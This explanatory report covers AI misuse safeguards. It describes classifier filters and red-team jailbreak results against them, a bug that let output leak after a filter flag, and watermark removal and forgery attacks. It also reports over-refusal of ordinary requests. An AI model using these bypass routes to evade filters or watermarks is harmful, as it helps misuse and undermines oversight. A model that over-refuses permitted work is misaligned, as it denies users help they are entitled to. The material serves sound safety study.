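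A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's score, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same level of detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think even these figures overstate the danger, because many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading and contained less useful help than their scores indicate. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. No test of the filter alone would have found this error.

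However, the researchers had set this first system to be so cautious that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which would have made it unusable as a product.

They then built a second system with smaller filters, more examples of permitted content and new rules that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of automatically constructed jailbreak attempts of kinds that the researchers had left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than questions on other topics. People did not spend thousands of hours attacking this system as they had the first, so the first system's results against human testers can't be assumed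 to hold for the second, with its low refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

They also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the human testers' prompts. These succeeded only 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, probably because testers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for the forbidden information. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, the input filter to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%. The output filter stopped about three quarters of what had got past the input filter, so the two filters' errors only partly overlapped.

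### Cheaper filters and fewer refusals

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to reduce the computation the filters needed so that they could run on everything. They first tested a version of the 2025 design further and found attacks that exploited the separation between its input and output filters. Two attacks that got past such filters also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

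The first change was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to bypass, but it required 50% more computation than the earlier pair of filters.

They next saved money by using two stages, in which a cheap filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better filter. The first filter can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. In this version, the first filter cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second filter costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, with more than three quarters of that spent on the first stage. The final version replaced the first filter with a probe, which is nearly free, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This cut the average cost to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

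The second stage never checks an attempt that the first stage misses, so using two stages does not lower the miss rate as the earlier example might suggest, and the designers have to set the first stage to catch nearly everything. The benefit of combining detectors that make different errors comes in the second stage, where the final system averages the scores of the probe and the filter with nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the filter's than the scores of two separate filters did with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters.

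Probes are hard to train because the label says whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give a score after every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

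Human testers attacked all four designs, trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a break as high-risk if it worked for more than five of the questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100% | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
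| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two filters in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk break, which took the successful tester 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

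The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in computation. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been as easy to break as the third, a result this good would have occurred about half the time. The four systems protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. They acknowledge that expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

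Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, about a third lower than the 0.073% for their own version of the 2025 paper's design. They also compare their rate with that paper's 0.38%, but the 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations, not a share of queries.

Even a very good filter may block mostly honest users. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A system that refuses 0.05% of queries refuses 50 in 100,000, so at most one in 50 refusals stops a real attempt.

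### How long government testers needed

Developers chose the questions, the testers and the definition of success in the evaluations above. AISI also tests safeguards in partnership with the leading companies, but has examined many companies' systems. By its 2025 report, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems produced forbidden information nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

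Bypassing guardrails had come to take more effort, though. AISI attacked two models released six months apart with requests related to biological weapons. An expert got past the first in about ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which is about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

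Safeguards were often much weaker on other subjects. Some recent systems still failed against simple, widely known jailbreaks, and some answered forbidden requests without any jailbreak. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences and which models it had chosen to protect. A filter for biological weapons does not stop requests for help with fraud, and subjects with many legitimate uses are harder to filter without blocking honest users.

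AISI's hours also measure something different from those in Anthropic's studies. Experts needed seven hours to succeed, whereas 1,736 hours is the total spent by many testers, most of whom failed. A high total can mean that a system is strong or that the testers were not very skilled, so expert teams' results deserve more weight than the number of hours alone.

### The 2026 models and their two levels of access

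By September 2026, Anthropic was using a similar design against misuse of its models for hacking. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can get Mythos, which has some of those filters relaxed. For cybersecurity, a probe checks all traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a language model. The combined results from the probe and the language model determine whether that traffic is blocked.

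On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. This makes a false alarm less disruptive for an honest user and limits what an attacker can gain by triggering the filter. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. But the older model then has to withstand the attack with its own safeguards. The software blogger paddo writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests happened on the fallback model.

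Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's defences against hacking requests:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did end up with one, with help from a second, less capable model.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
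- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both good and bad uses. It obtained useful information for two, both from the second group.

The four sessions at Trajectory Labs show a limit of any guardrail that judges requests to one model. After reviewing the sessions, Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests to Fable 5.1. A stricter filter might have stopped those requests, but it would also have blocked work that Anthropic wants defenders to be able to do.

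The company sets some of these limits according to who is more likely to need the help. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, which a program's owners usually have, but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only those. Honest researchers who need to examine compiled programs have to apply for vetted access.

Anthropic doesn't expect its filters to be perfect, so it also ranks jailbreaks by severity. It considers how much ability an attacker gains, how many different tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others could find the same method. A jailbreak that took an expert weeks and helps with one minor task rates as low severity on all four criteria. Anthropic reports that it had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. This ranking is more informative than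 a single success rate, although Anthropic judges the severity itself.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure all the performance lost to these guardrails. paddo reports, from a table Anthropic published, that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because of its hacking filters. The affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking. A programmer may never see a refusal but still get worse results because a false alarm has passed the task to an older model.

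Anthropic kept the two levels when it released the next versions in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. Vetting applicants is useful where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker, because no filter can tell from the text alone which of them is asking.

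### Guardrails on open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on the trained refusals, and AISI reports that anyone can remove them cheaply with basic techniques. The developer also can't repair a weakness in copies others already have. AISI found that attacks broke open-weight models about as quickly as the less well-defended closed ones. Researchers have therefore looked for protections that remain in the weights after retraining.

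One approach is tamper-resistant training. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed rehearsing the attack while the model is still in training. The developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for a harmful task, then adjusts the original weights so that the retraining works less well. In simplified form, the developer wants to

> minimise E_ordinary(w) − λ × (average of E_harmful(A(w)) over simulated attacks A)

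where w stands for the model's weights and A(w) for the weights after a simulated attack. E_ordinary is the error on ordinary tasks and E_harmful the error on harmful ones. A good solution keeps the first error small and the second large, even after the attacker has finished. The number λ sets how much the developer will sacrifice for this protection.

The method can only simulate attacks that the developer has thought of. Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences of this type and found that modest changes in how the attacker retrained the model could undo the protection. They also warned that such defences are very hard to evaluate, since a defence can look durable only because its testers chose an attack it happened to withstand. The early watermarks for neural networks had the same problem when their designers tested them only against routine fine-tuning.

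The other approach is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the model was never trained on the material, the attacker has to train it on that material, which requires suitable data, more computing power and some expertise.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this in 2025 with models of 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted retraining on as much as 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with earlier protections had withstood. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, so the method offers little protection against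 an attacker who already has the right documents. In its report, AISI calls this line of work early evidence and says it remains unclear how precisely filtering can remove one ability without affecting others.

Hacking is a harder case than biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing a good one. The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering in this area after two governments assessed its earlier model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the model shortly after its release on 16 July, when Moonshot still planned to publish the weights later that month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but that its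 safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

Moonshot cut material about cyberattacks from the training of its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the cuts covered both the collection of text and the practice tasks that the model learned from by trial and error. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%.

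The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model still made about five sixths of the improvement over K3 that it would have made without the cuts. It remained strong at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot seems to have preserved the useful skill but removed only a small part of the dangerous one. These scores are for the model as released, and they don't measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by retraining it, which O'Brien and colleagues tested for biology.

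Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing the weights of a model that could hack better than any already freely available, a more limited aim than making a model that can't hack. By the company's own figures, an open model from its rival DeepSeek already scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro stayed just below that.

AISI argues that strong guardrails on the most capable closed models are worthwhile even if open models later catch up. The guardrails delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives defenders time to repair software or prepare in other ways. The delay may be short. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and, even with the cuts, solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks.

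## From 2022: watermarks on AI-generated text and images, and whether they can last

A guardrail only affects what a model writes, so the developer needs some other way to recognise an answer once a user has copied it out of a chatbot. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed marking text through the random choices a language model makes as it writes. Most text watermarks since then also work through these choices, including the one Google uses for Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude.

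### A secret key instead of chance

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software normally picks one at random in those proportions. (Models actually choose tokens, but whole words make the examples easier to follow.) Aaronson replaced the random draw with a calculation. A function with a secret key takes the last few words and gives each candidate word i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model's probability for the word is pᵢ, the software picks the word with the largest value of

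> rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose the model gives "cloudy" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. The two values are then about 0.31 and 0.57, so the software writes "overcast". Across all possible keys, the software would choose "cloudy" 60% of the time, just as it would without a watermark. Researchers call a watermark with this property distortion-free.

To check a text, the detector recalculates r for each word. Words in a marked text tend to have high values of r, so the detector adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over the whole text. In unmarked text, each word contributes 1 on average. In marked text, a word chosen from two equally likely options contributes 1.5 on average, and a word chosen from four contributes about 2.1. A marked text of 400 words, each chosen from two equally likely options, would therefore score around 600, while an unmarked text of that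 length would score around 400, give or take 20. A word that had a probability of 1 still contributes only 1 on average, because the key could not affect the choice.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) point out in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* that with a fixed key, the same prompt produces the same answer every time, so a user who asks for a second version gets the first one again.

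### Counting favoured words

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simpler method in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. Before picking a word, it raises the score of every favoured word by a fixed amount δ, which multiplies that word's odds against an unfavoured one by e^δ. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If the only two candidates are equally likely and one is on the list, its probability rises from 50% to 88%.

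The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the favoured words and works out how surprising the count would be in an unmarked text:

> z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of words, s is the number of favoured ones, and γ is the share that would be favoured by chance. The result, z, is the distance of s from its expected value in standard deviations. If γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 400 words should contain about 200 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 10. A text of that length with 240 favoured words has z = 4. A text of 100 words with the same 60% share has 60 favoured words instead of the expected 50, but the standard deviation is 5, so z is only 2.

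Factual text weakens the signal further. If the model has no real choice for half of the words, because they belong to names, dates or fixed phrases, only half of those words will be favoured. If 60% of the words in the other half of the text are favoured, the overall share is 55%, and reaching the same score takes four times as much text.

| Text | Favoured words | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
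|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, all freely chosen | 60 | 2 | About 1 in 44 |
| 400 words, all freely chosen | 240 | 4 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 400 words, half of them fixed | 220 | 2 | About 1 in 44 |
| 1,600 words, half of them fixed | 880 | 4 | About 1 in 32,000 |

Suppose a school checks 1,000 answers of 100 words each, 50 of which come from the marked model, and flags every answer with a z of at least 2. It will catch only about 25 of the 50, because 2 is the average z for marked texts of that length and about half fall below it. It will also flag about 22 of the 950 honest answers, so nearly half of its accusations will be false. With answers of 400 words and a threshold of 4, it will still catch about 25 but will probably accuse nobody falsely. To catch nearly all the marked answers without more false accusations, the school would need longer texts or a stronger mark.

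A stronger watermark damages the text more. If the right word has a probability of 99.9% but isn't on the list, and the only alternative is on it, δ = 2 raises the chance of an error from 0.1% to 0.7%. The detector's calculation also assumes that each word is separate evidence. When a poem repeats a line, the same words follow the same words again, and the detector must count them only once or it will treat one coincidence as several.

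Even so, a watermark protects students from false accusations better than software that judges whether a text sounds like AI. Goedecke (2026) notes in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark. Some detectors that don't rely on watermarks have also been biased against people writing in a second language. A watermark based on a random key avoids that bias because the key is unrelated to anyone's writing style.

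### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024. It chooses each word by a knockout tournament. In a single round, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, and a keyed function gives every word in the vocabulary a 1 or a 0. A 1 beats a 0, and the software settles ties at random. If q is the total probability of all the words with a 1, a word that had probability p before the round now has probability

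> p(2 − q) if its number is 1, or p(1 − q) if its number is 0

If "cloudy" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "cloudy" has a 1, its probability rises to 75%. Some keys favour "overcast", and half of all keys give both words the same number, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Averaged over all keys, the probability of "cloudy" is still 50%. In practice there are many rounds, each with new numbers, and the detector checks whether the words of a text have more 1s than expected by chance.

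According to tianpan.co's *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026), the detector doesn't need to run the language model, and it can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no. For most short texts, "uncertain" is the accurate result.

### More room in a picture

Goedecke explains that images are easier to watermark than text because they contain a lot of noise that people can't see, whereas readers notice almost any change to a sentence. A 512-by-512-pixel image with three colour channels has 786,432 values in which to hide a signal, compared with a few hundred word choices in a short essay. But ordinary processing, such as compression, alters nearly all of those values at once, while people usually copy text exactly.

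Some companies still add a watermark to a finished picture, as Cox and colleagues did in 1995. Others add it while the model is making the picture. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture in small steps. The model's owner can use a key to choose the starting noise. The detector then works backwards from a suspect picture to estimate that noise and compares the estimate with the key. Meta's Stable Signature instead changes the generator so every picture it makes carries the watermark.

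A mark in the starting noise can affect the whole composition, so an attacker has no unmarked original to recover. One recent design chooses the noise using a pseudorandom code, which is meant to make it indistinguishable from ordinary noise to anyone without the key, however many pictures they collect. The code is also redundant enough for the detector to tolerate errors in its estimate of the starting noise.

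### How often removal and forgery work

Methods for removing image watermarks vary widely in effectiveness. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested five of them against a pseudorandom-code watermark. One removed the mark from only 2 of 186 pictures, another from two thirds, and the other three from every picture. In a second test, on 150 pictures per method, those three again removed every mark, but only one kept all 150 pictures within the quality limit, while the other two kept 64 and 6. An average removal rate across the methods would be a poor measure of the watermark's strength, because an attacker can choose the method that works.

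The most successful method in that comparison came from the University of Waterloo. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that it worked more than half the time on several systems, including Google's SynthID for images, without knowing the images' origin or the type of watermark. It succeeded much more often against the pseudorandom code, so strong cryptography in a watermark does not by itself make it hard to erase.

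With text, researchers have paid more attention to forgery. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zürich showed that an outsider could learn enough about several leading watermarks from a model's answers to remove and forge them, with average success rates of over 80%. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who had found similar problems, said in MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) that the work showed the need for caution before using such detectors on a large scale. Jovanović still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI text.

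Some of the trouble comes from conflicting goals. Pang (2024), in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, argues that common design choices leave text watermarks open to removal or forgery. One such choice is how many preceding words determine the favoured list. If the list depends on the last four words, changing one word also disturbs the lists for the next four, so light editing damages the mark badly. If the same list applies everywhere, an edit affects only the word that changed, but the favoured words are more common in everything the model writes, and an outsider can discover them by counting.

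A watermark's robustness can help a forger. A watermark that survives small edits will survive the insertion of the word "not", so someone can reverse the meaning of a marked statement and the detector will still attribute the altered statement to the company's model, which never produced it.

### The case that no watermark can last

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermark design can be strong. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without clearly reducing the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes.

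The proof depends on the attacker having to preserve only the quality of the text. A student who wants to hand in a watermarked essay undetected, for example, can replace it with any essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a function Q(x, y), which grades an answer y to a prompt x from 0 to 1, and don't require the new answer to resemble the old one.

They first assume that the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the standard of the marked model. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can turn any good answer into practically any other. The attacker keeps a change if the judged quality hasn't fallen and discards it otherwise. This process is a random walk, and it has "mixed" when its current position no longer shows where it started.

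The impossibility then follows from the limit on false positives. Recall that, for any content made without the key, the detector must have at most a small chance ε of finding a mark. The walk never uses the key. Once it has mixed, the current text is like any other good answer that someone might have written without the key. If d(t) is the distance from perfect mixing after t steps, then

> Pr[the detector still finds the mark] ≤ ε + d(t)

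As the walk continues, d(t) shrinks towards zero. Hiding the key better or keeping the design secret doesn't fix this, since the attacker uses neither the key nor the design. The attacker also doesn't need a model as good as the marked one, as long as a weaker model can make the changes and there is some way to grade the results.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking work is usually easier than producing it. They defend the second by pointing out that watermarking also requires a prompt to have many good answers. If a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a sum in a set format, the model cannot vary its output to embed a mark.

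They also give a thought experiment to explain why progress in AI should favour the attacker. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition that about one answer in N satisfies. A model capable of meeting the condition would have only about one answer left to give, so its owner would have no room to add a watermark. The more precisely a model can follow instructions, the less room there is for one. The models of 2023 could not do the necessary arithmetic, and the real attack works differently.

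Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks on a small language model, Llama 2 7B. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three final averages are below the threshold a detector would use even if its owner tolerated 5% false positives, though some individual texts may have scored above it. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the marked originals, but only where the attack had removed the watermark. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

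The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks. A company can still use one to keep its own output out of its training data, to trace exact copies, or to make cheating less convenient. The theorem also doesn't cover forgery or attackers who need one particular text. For example, someone who wants to pass off a marked translation of a contract can't replace it with a different contract of equal quality. Most importantly for anyone using a watermark today, the theorem doesn't specify how many steps a real text takes to mix.

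### What happened when others tried the walk

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and newer model, write 270 texts with three watermarks in response to prompts for school essays, journalism and stories. They then altered the texts for up to 1,000 steps, using seven methods that ranged from changing single words to rewriting the whole document.

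To test mixing, they took two different answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only guess and would be right half the time. Llama identified the correct starting answer in 98.84% of 4,555 tests. A stronger model resolved 49 of the remaining 53, and a third resolved the last four, so every text still had traces of its origin.

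That is good evidence against rapid mixing, but it doesn't show that the watermarks survived. A text can lose every word the watermark favoured and still keep the argument, examples and paragraph order that reveal which text it came from. Under the theorem, full mixing guarantees that the watermark is removed, but an attacker may remove it well before that point.

To test the other assumption, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human judgements on 795 altered texts and compared them with those of automatic judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained further for the task, scored 77.4% on a measure that combines missed damage and false alarms. These errors build up over a long walk. If one in ten accepted changes does some damage, the chance that 20 in a row do none is only 12%.

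The third experiment measured removal directly, and on average the walks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. The rate fell to 10.5% when people checked whether the texts had kept their quality, so about three in five of the apparent successes had damaged the text.

These rates are much lower than Zhang and colleagues' results might suggest, but they probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because they average over different kinds of alteration, including some that suit the attacker poorly. The full attacks also used a cheaper judge than the best one in the comparison, the further-trained GPT-4o, because Harel-Canada and colleagues considered the large commercial models too expensive to consult at every step. When the cheaper judge approved a change, people agreed only about 66% of the time that the quality had held up, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o.

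Watermarks were easier to remove from images. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested Zhang and colleagues' random walk on 150 pictures, and it removed the pseudorandom-code mark from all of them, but fewer than half stayed within the quality limit. In both media, the attacker's main difficulty was preserving quality, and the text marks were also hard to remove.

### Whether better models would change the result

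Both assumptions failed in the text experiments, but neither failure looks permanent. Developers can train models to judge quality better. Further training raised one of Harel-Canada and colleagues' judges from 70.9% to 76.9%, and the models they used date from 2024 and early 2025. A better writing model could also make larger changes without spoiling the text, which should make a walk mix faster. Zhang and colleagues' prediction that the attacker's position will improve remains plausible, though their claim that the assumptions already held was too strong for the text systems Harel-Canada and colleagues tested.

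However, the theorem is interesting only if the attacker's own tools are weaker than the watermarked model. As Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, someone with an equally good unmarked model can ignore the marked text and generate a new answer. Better downloadable models would make watermarks easier to remove, but would also give people less reason to remove them. The second effect may matter more to a school that wants to know whether a student used AI, because even a perfect watermark on one company's model can't identify text from another company's model.

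The owner is in a somewhat better position with images when the attacker wants to publish a specific picture, because a new picture of equal quality is no substitute. The attacker then has to meet the stricter requirement from the first section, that the result resemble the original, and the theorem does not show that this is always possible.

### Marks tied to meaning, and protection on both sides

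Text watermarks are harder to remove when the meaning of the preceding text determines the favoured list. If someone replaces "doctor" with "physician", the meaning hardly changes, so the detector can still rebuild roughly the same list for the words that follow. Two of the three watermarks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested use this idea. One of these two also leaves alone the words the model is nearly certain of, which avoids some of the damage to factual text described above.

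This helps against an editor who wants to preserve the meaning. The theorem still applies, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker will accept a different essay. Detection can also become less exact, since the detector has to measure meaning with another model, and two passages that a reader would call equivalent may still get different lists.

Protecting a watermark against forgery tends to require that it break when the text is edited, which conflicts with making it hard to remove. The owner of a digital signature creates it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with a public one. It becomes invalid if a single character changes, so it can show that nobody has altered a statement but can't be used to recognise a paraphrase. In 2023 Fairoze and colleagues found a way to embed such a signature in the wording of a text, so that outsiders can check the mark without being able to create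 new ones. A forger can also try to learn a watermark's pattern from examples. A distortion-free mark hides the pattern in any single answer, but not necessarily across many answers from the same key. Some newer designs, including pseudorandom codes, aim to ensure that no efficient test can tell marked output from unmarked output, even after many queries.

Combining the two is difficult because the owner has to decide which changes should break the mark. It should survive a spelling correction but break when someone adds the word "not". A mark tied to meaning is a reasonable compromise if its measure of meaning treats those two edits differently, which is hard when both change only a few letters. An attacker who knows the design can choose whichever is easier, removal or forgery, so a watermark's score against removal means little without its score against forgery.

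### Traces left by removal

Owners of image watermarks can also look for signs of attempted removal. Goonatilake and Ateniese (May 2026, discussed in the first section) found such traces in the output of all six removal methods they tested. One method removed only 1% of marks, but their detector for it still recognised 99.8% of its outputs, so the trace doesn't depend on whether the removal succeeded. A single detector trained on all six methods recognised 97.6% of their outputs.

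The researchers checked whether something simpler could explain the trace detector's results. For one method, file size alone separated the processed pictures from the others moderately well. But the detector performed just as well after they converted all the pictures to a format that made every file the same size. Depending on the method, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of legitimate pictures that had gone through a light version of the same kind of processing.

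Ordinary recompression, which happens when people store or share pictures, weakens the evidence. With false positives limited to 1%, the detection rate for one removal method fell from about 97% after light recompression to 75% after stronger recompression. With a limit of 0.1%, it fell to about 28%. Training the detector on recompressed pictures might recover some of this loss, but Goonatilake and Ateniese did not test that.

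They did test an attacker who adjusts pictures to get past a known trace detector. Almost every adjusted picture got past it, but a newly trained detector then separated them perfectly from clean ones. The defender therefore has an advantage as long as it can collect examples of the latest method and retrain, which a large platform can do more easily than a newspaper.

A trace also proves less than a watermark. With a pseudorandom-code mark, nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones made by the same generator, and this must remain true after both go through the same removal process. The trace detector can show that someone processed the picture, but not that it ever carried a mark. A photograph processed with similar software for an innocent reason would look equally suspicious.

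The trace can also be avoided, at least in theory. In Goonatilake and Ateniese's idealised construction, the remover keeps a picture's content and redraws all the fine detail, with exactly the variation found in clean pictures of that kind. Current methods don't come close, but better image generators would bring attackers nearer to this ideal.

### When a watermark changes a refusal

A text watermark can also interfere with a guardrail, since both depend on which words the model picks. Journalists including Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reported this in September 2026, based on *The Provenance Tax*, a study by Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI. Verma and colleagues had found the effect with other watermarks more than a year earlier.

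A distortion-free watermark leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible keys, so it can change the model's behavior under the particular key a company uses. Suppose a model would refuse a certain harmful request 95% of the time. With Aaronson's method and a fixed key, the software gives the same response to that prompt every time. For about one key in 20, that response is the harmful answer, and users of a service with such a key will get it whenever they ask. SynthID-Text's output is more random, but the key still biases each choice of token.

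Verma and colleagues tested seven models, with between 1.5 billion and 27 billion parameters, without a watermark, with the favoured-word method and with Aaronson's. The effect on safety varied by model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it became more cautious about everything. Its refusals of harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, rose by 14.2% with the favoured-word mark and 43.5% with Aaronson's. Qwen2-7B refused harmless requests less often, by 7.0% and 9.1%, and gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% and 3.9%. All the models became less truthful, more so with the favoured-word mark. Selecting the most fluent answers didn't repair the damage, so a company that checks only whether marked text reads well could miss it.

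In these tests, the model sampled freely from its own probabilities. Many products make the model stick more closely to its most likely words, so the watermark has less influence on word choice. Verma and colleagues saw appreciable effects only above a certain level of randomness, a little below what they describe as typical for products.

Lasso Security studied how the distortion-free form of SynthID-Text affects both refusals and agents. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by sending an email or searching a database. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *Lasso* that small changes in wording matter more for agents, because replacing "cloudy" with "overcast" is harmless, but replacing one account number or recipient with another may not be. The company ran each task twice with the same settings, once with the watermark and once without. Six of the seven models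 did worse with the watermark on a standard test of whether a model calls the right tool with the right details.

*Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports how watermarking affects refusals. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the watermarked and unwatermarked versions differed in whether they refused on 6.0% of requests under normal conditions and on 23.5% under prompt injection, in which hostile text tries to override the model's instructions. Watermarking raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by up to 12.5 percentage points. If the 23.5% and 12.5-point figures come from the same run, the watermark turned a refusal into an answer for 18% of requests and an answer into a refusal for 5.5%. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the net change leaves out nearly half of them, which is why Lasso Security reports both numbers.

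Disagreement alone is weak evidence of harm, because a model that chooses words at random will sometimes disagree with itself. Lasso Security compared the watermark with a change in the randomness setting and found that the watermark had a larger effect on some models. The rise in harmful answers is more worrying, but it varied with the model and the key. All seven models were open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures can't be applied directly to Gemini or Claude. Those services also have filters outside the model, which check the text regardless of how the model chose the words.

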